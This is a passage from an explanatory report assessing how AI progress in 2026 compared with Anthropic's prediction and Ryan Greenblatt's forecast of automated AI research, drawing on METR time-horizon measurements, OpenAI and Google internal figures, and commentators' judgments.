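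The starting date matters more. If the trend is only three and a half years old, the same formula gives an 18% chance of an upward break, so 11% is not an upper bound. But *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, since it gives them a 50% chance in the first period. The rule also counts upward breaks of any size, while Anthropic's prediction requires the doubling time to fall to less than a fifth of what Greenblatt expected. The calculation is therefore too crude to show that 6% is a better estimate than, say, 2% or 10%.

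Another commenter suspected that Anthropic did not hold the prediction very strongly, because the company rarely mentioned it despite its importance and nobody else could reconstruct the reasoning from the same data. The commenter guessed that it was a "slightly stale" company line that nobody had officially withdrawn, and expected Anthropic either to update it or to quietly stop mentioning it. Anthropic gave vaguer dates in 2026, which fits this guess but would also fit a sincere prediction that the company later revised.

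Someone else argued that Anthropic could not believe in AGI by 2027 if it projected only $70 billion of revenue for 2028. Others replied that no company could account for a "country of geniuses" in an earnings forecast, and that AI companies had reasons to keep their projections low. If the prediction was only an outdated company position, then Greenblatt's working assumption of 50% overstated Anthropic's confidence, and he had less reason to raise his estimate because of the company's view.

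## How has AI progress in 2026 compared with the two forecasts?

The first milestone in the proposed timeline was that by March 2026, AI would usually complete a day's engineering work inside an AI company, and engineers would be 1.8 times as fast. As far as anyone could measure, AI roughly met it.

METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that month. Half of that is 8 hours, or one working day, which Greenblatt hadn't expected until December. But the measurement is rough. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people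 would need for them.

Anthropic appeared to claim that Mythos made its staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called this very unlikely if it meant a fourfold speed-up of all technical work. His low-confidence guess was about 1.75x for research engineering, which is almost the proposed timeline's figure for March and exactly his own forecast for the end of the year.

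### Greenblatt's correction

In April, Greenblatt announced that he had raised his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster. Several new models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he thought companies would train their next ones with much more computing power.

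He had been most wrong about large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, where AI's time horizon was about 20 times METR's figure. He guessed that on 1 March, the length at which publicly available models could complete half of such tasks was somewhere between a month and several years, as long as the tasks needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the length was much shorter. Redwood Research says the AI writes a set of tests, then keeps changing its program until more of them pass. It can make many bad decisions because the tests catch most of them.

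Greenblatt gave an AI two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. It did much worse on an AI research task, which was to improve something experts had already optimized. It made about as much progress on that task as a strong professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and wasn't good at finding ideas or choosing between them.

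This makes some of the proposed timeline's examples less useful as tests. Greenblatt's example for October or November, rebuilding the Rust compiler, is the kind of task at which AI turned out to be furthest ahead. By the spring, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely on its own. An AI could therefore rebuild the Rust compiler while still failing at most of the two-week tasks that the timeline expects it to complete in June.

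Most AI research is harder to check. Experiments can be very expensive, and someone has to choose them and interpret the results. Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was quite bad in many fields and was improving substantially more slowly than its other skills. So even after such a large surprise, he still put the probability below 30% for a date 18 months after Anthropic's deadline.

### From June to December

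METR updated its measurements on 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

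GPT-6 Astra was in use by September. If a working week is 40 hours, Greenblatt's rule gives an internal time horizon of about 20 hours. The table compares this with the two forecasts. Its last column uses METR's measurements for March and September, and extends the 3.6-month trend from September to estimate the values for June and December.

| 2026 | Proposed timeline | Greenblatt's forecast | METR's figure, halved |
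|---|---|---|---|
| March | a day (8 hours) | 3 hours | at least 8 hours |
| June | two weeks (80 hours) | 4 hours | about 11 hours |
| September | many months | 6 hours | about 20 hours |
| December | full automation of research engineering | 9 hours | about 36 hours |

AI was on the proposed timeline in March but then fell far behind it. The timeline would have passed 20-hour tasks in April, so AI was about five months late by September. Because the timeline gets steeper, by then it predicted that AI could do tasks that take many months, while AI could actually do tasks that take two and a half working days. Greenblatt's own forecast was too slow. At his doubling time of 5.5 months, AI would not have reached 20 hours until about June 2027.

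Errors in METR's figures could change how far Greenblatt was off, but they are very unlikely to put progress back on the proposed timeline. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 20-hour figure could therefore be anything from 9 to 46 hours, still well short of the 80 hours due in June. Greenblatt also wrote in April that the internal time horizon might be a third of METR's figure instead of half, which would lower the 20 hours to 13.

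The same proportional increase in task length is harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in the length of tasks AI could do was less impressive than it looked, but the growth in 2026 was all at longer tasks, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

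AI did badly on the new open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work like this because nobody can quickly and automatically check whether an answer is good. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

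### Measurements inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has now published something close to the internal time horizon, which Greenblatt had to estimate. In a study OpenAI released on 18 November, its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (reported by Udinmwen, 2026, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). That suggests an internal time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with 20 hours under the halving rule and about 7 in Greenblatt's forecast. If OpenAI's figure is the right one to use, AI was behind both forecasts.

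Success also depended heavily on the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference. In the proposed timeline, AI could usually make real inference code substantially more efficient by March. OpenAI's tasks may differ from that work, but a 25% success rate is hard to reconcile with "usually".

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that METR's method would give the best AI a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes.

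The 26.7 hours seems too high, because Naam derived it from scores on other benchmarks. Greenblatt had expected an AI with a 16-hour time horizon at 50% reliability to have a 3-hour horizon at 80%. By the same ratio, METR's 40 hours at 50% would correspond to 7.5 hours at 80%. That is still almost 40 times OpenAI's figure, a far larger gap than halving could explain. Naam gets a similar ratio, 33, when he compares the same models.

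There are reasons not to simply replace the halving rule with OpenAI's numbers. OpenAI's tasks include research as well as engineering, and some may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. And Greenblatt's starting point of 1.5 hours for October 2025 also came from halving METR's figure. If that figure should always have been divided by about 15 instead, AI started from about 12 minutes and has still improved very quickly. Naam replies that the internal figures are also growing much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October.

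OpenAI itself was more positive in September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a weaker version of the proposed timeline's September milestone, in which AI does a junior research engineer's job and completes 90% of tasks lasting a few weeks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

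### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

The best evidence for Anthropic's prediction comes from METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them, but let them use its models for the work for free.

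METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. It was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

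METR guessed that AI's help caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning, so outsiders cannot check it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

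Greenblatt's model of how engineers' speed affects AI progress can be run backwards to see what engineer speed-up this implies. Neither he nor METR has published this calculation. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it added 0.72 to the pace of AI progress. With the values that Greenblatt considered charitable to people expecting fast progress, the engineer speed-up is

X = (1 + 0.72/0.65)^(1/0.42) ≈ 6

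With values closer to Greenblatt's best guess, the answer is about 11. If the starting point is METR's lower figure of 1.4, the two answers are about 2.6 and 3.7.

The proposed timeline reaches almost 3x in June and about 5x in September, while Greenblatt forecast 1.75x for December. Even the lower figure puts Anthropic near the June milestone, and the higher one puts it past September's. Greenblatt's 1.75x would make AI progress 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast, at the bottom of METR's range.

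Small changes in the pace of AI progress change these numbers a lot. The model also leaves out AI's help in generating training data. If AI helps mostly in that way, progress could double even if engineers were far less than six times as fast. The benchmarks behind METR's figure have clear answers, so they measure the skills that have improved most.

Cotra reached a similar result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasoned that better algorithms are only one source of AI progress, so they must be arriving two to three times as fast if overall progress has doubled. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if it matters as much as labour, the labour speed-up must be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. She raised this to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally report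 about 12. Her estimate isn't independent of Greenblatt's model, since he helped her build hers, and the staff's self-reports are weak evidence.

Time horizons do not show the same acceleration. In April, Greenblatt put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, and METR's latest figure is 3.6. One explanation is that METR publishes time horizons only for public models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public scores could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that including its unreleased models rules out this reading. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits the scores quite well.

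In September, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2, then unreleased, and found it substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. But METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. That is consistent with the proposed timeline, which doesn't reach full automation until February 2027.

### Code written by AI, and research led by AI

In March 2025, the month of Anthropic's prediction, Amodei also forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, Greenblatt doubted that this had happened even at Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Amodei's forecast therefore came true at his own company no later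 than a year after its deadline.

This is weak support for his other prediction, because AI can write nearly all of a company's code without making the company much more productive. If an engineer writes 10 lines and AI adds 90, AI's share is 90%, but some of those lines may replace code the engineer would have written anyway, and others may not have been worth writing. The amount of code is no better as a measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, it reported over 45 times the 2024 level, but engineers are unlikely to have become more than five times as productive in three months.

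Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is closer to what Greenblatt wanted to know. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. But the ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and leading work under supervision is much less than doing it without people. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the figures and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's date is about ten months later than the proposed timeline's, and after Greenblatt's deadline for powerful AI. It also depends on the trend from six months of data continuing.

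### How others judged the year

Like Greenblatt, Cotra underestimated AI progress in 2026. In January, she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's tasks by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Greenblatt's forecast corresponds to about 18 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative because METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By autumn, AI had reached roughly 40 hours.

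Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's assessment surprised so many people, including METR's own staff. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. He thinks Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that extrapolating its progress gives full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. By October, the proposed timeline is about three months ahead of *AI 2027*. If Mowshowitz is right, AI's effect on research at Anthropic is therefore roughly on the schedule that the company's prediction implied.

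Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *AI 2027*'s recent updates still point to an early takeoff, and he thinks its forecasts should now change to fit what AI does in real work. He also criticizes Anthropic for publishing less about AI's real-world work than its competitors while warning that AI may soon double its pace of progress. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime skeptic of such forecasts, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.
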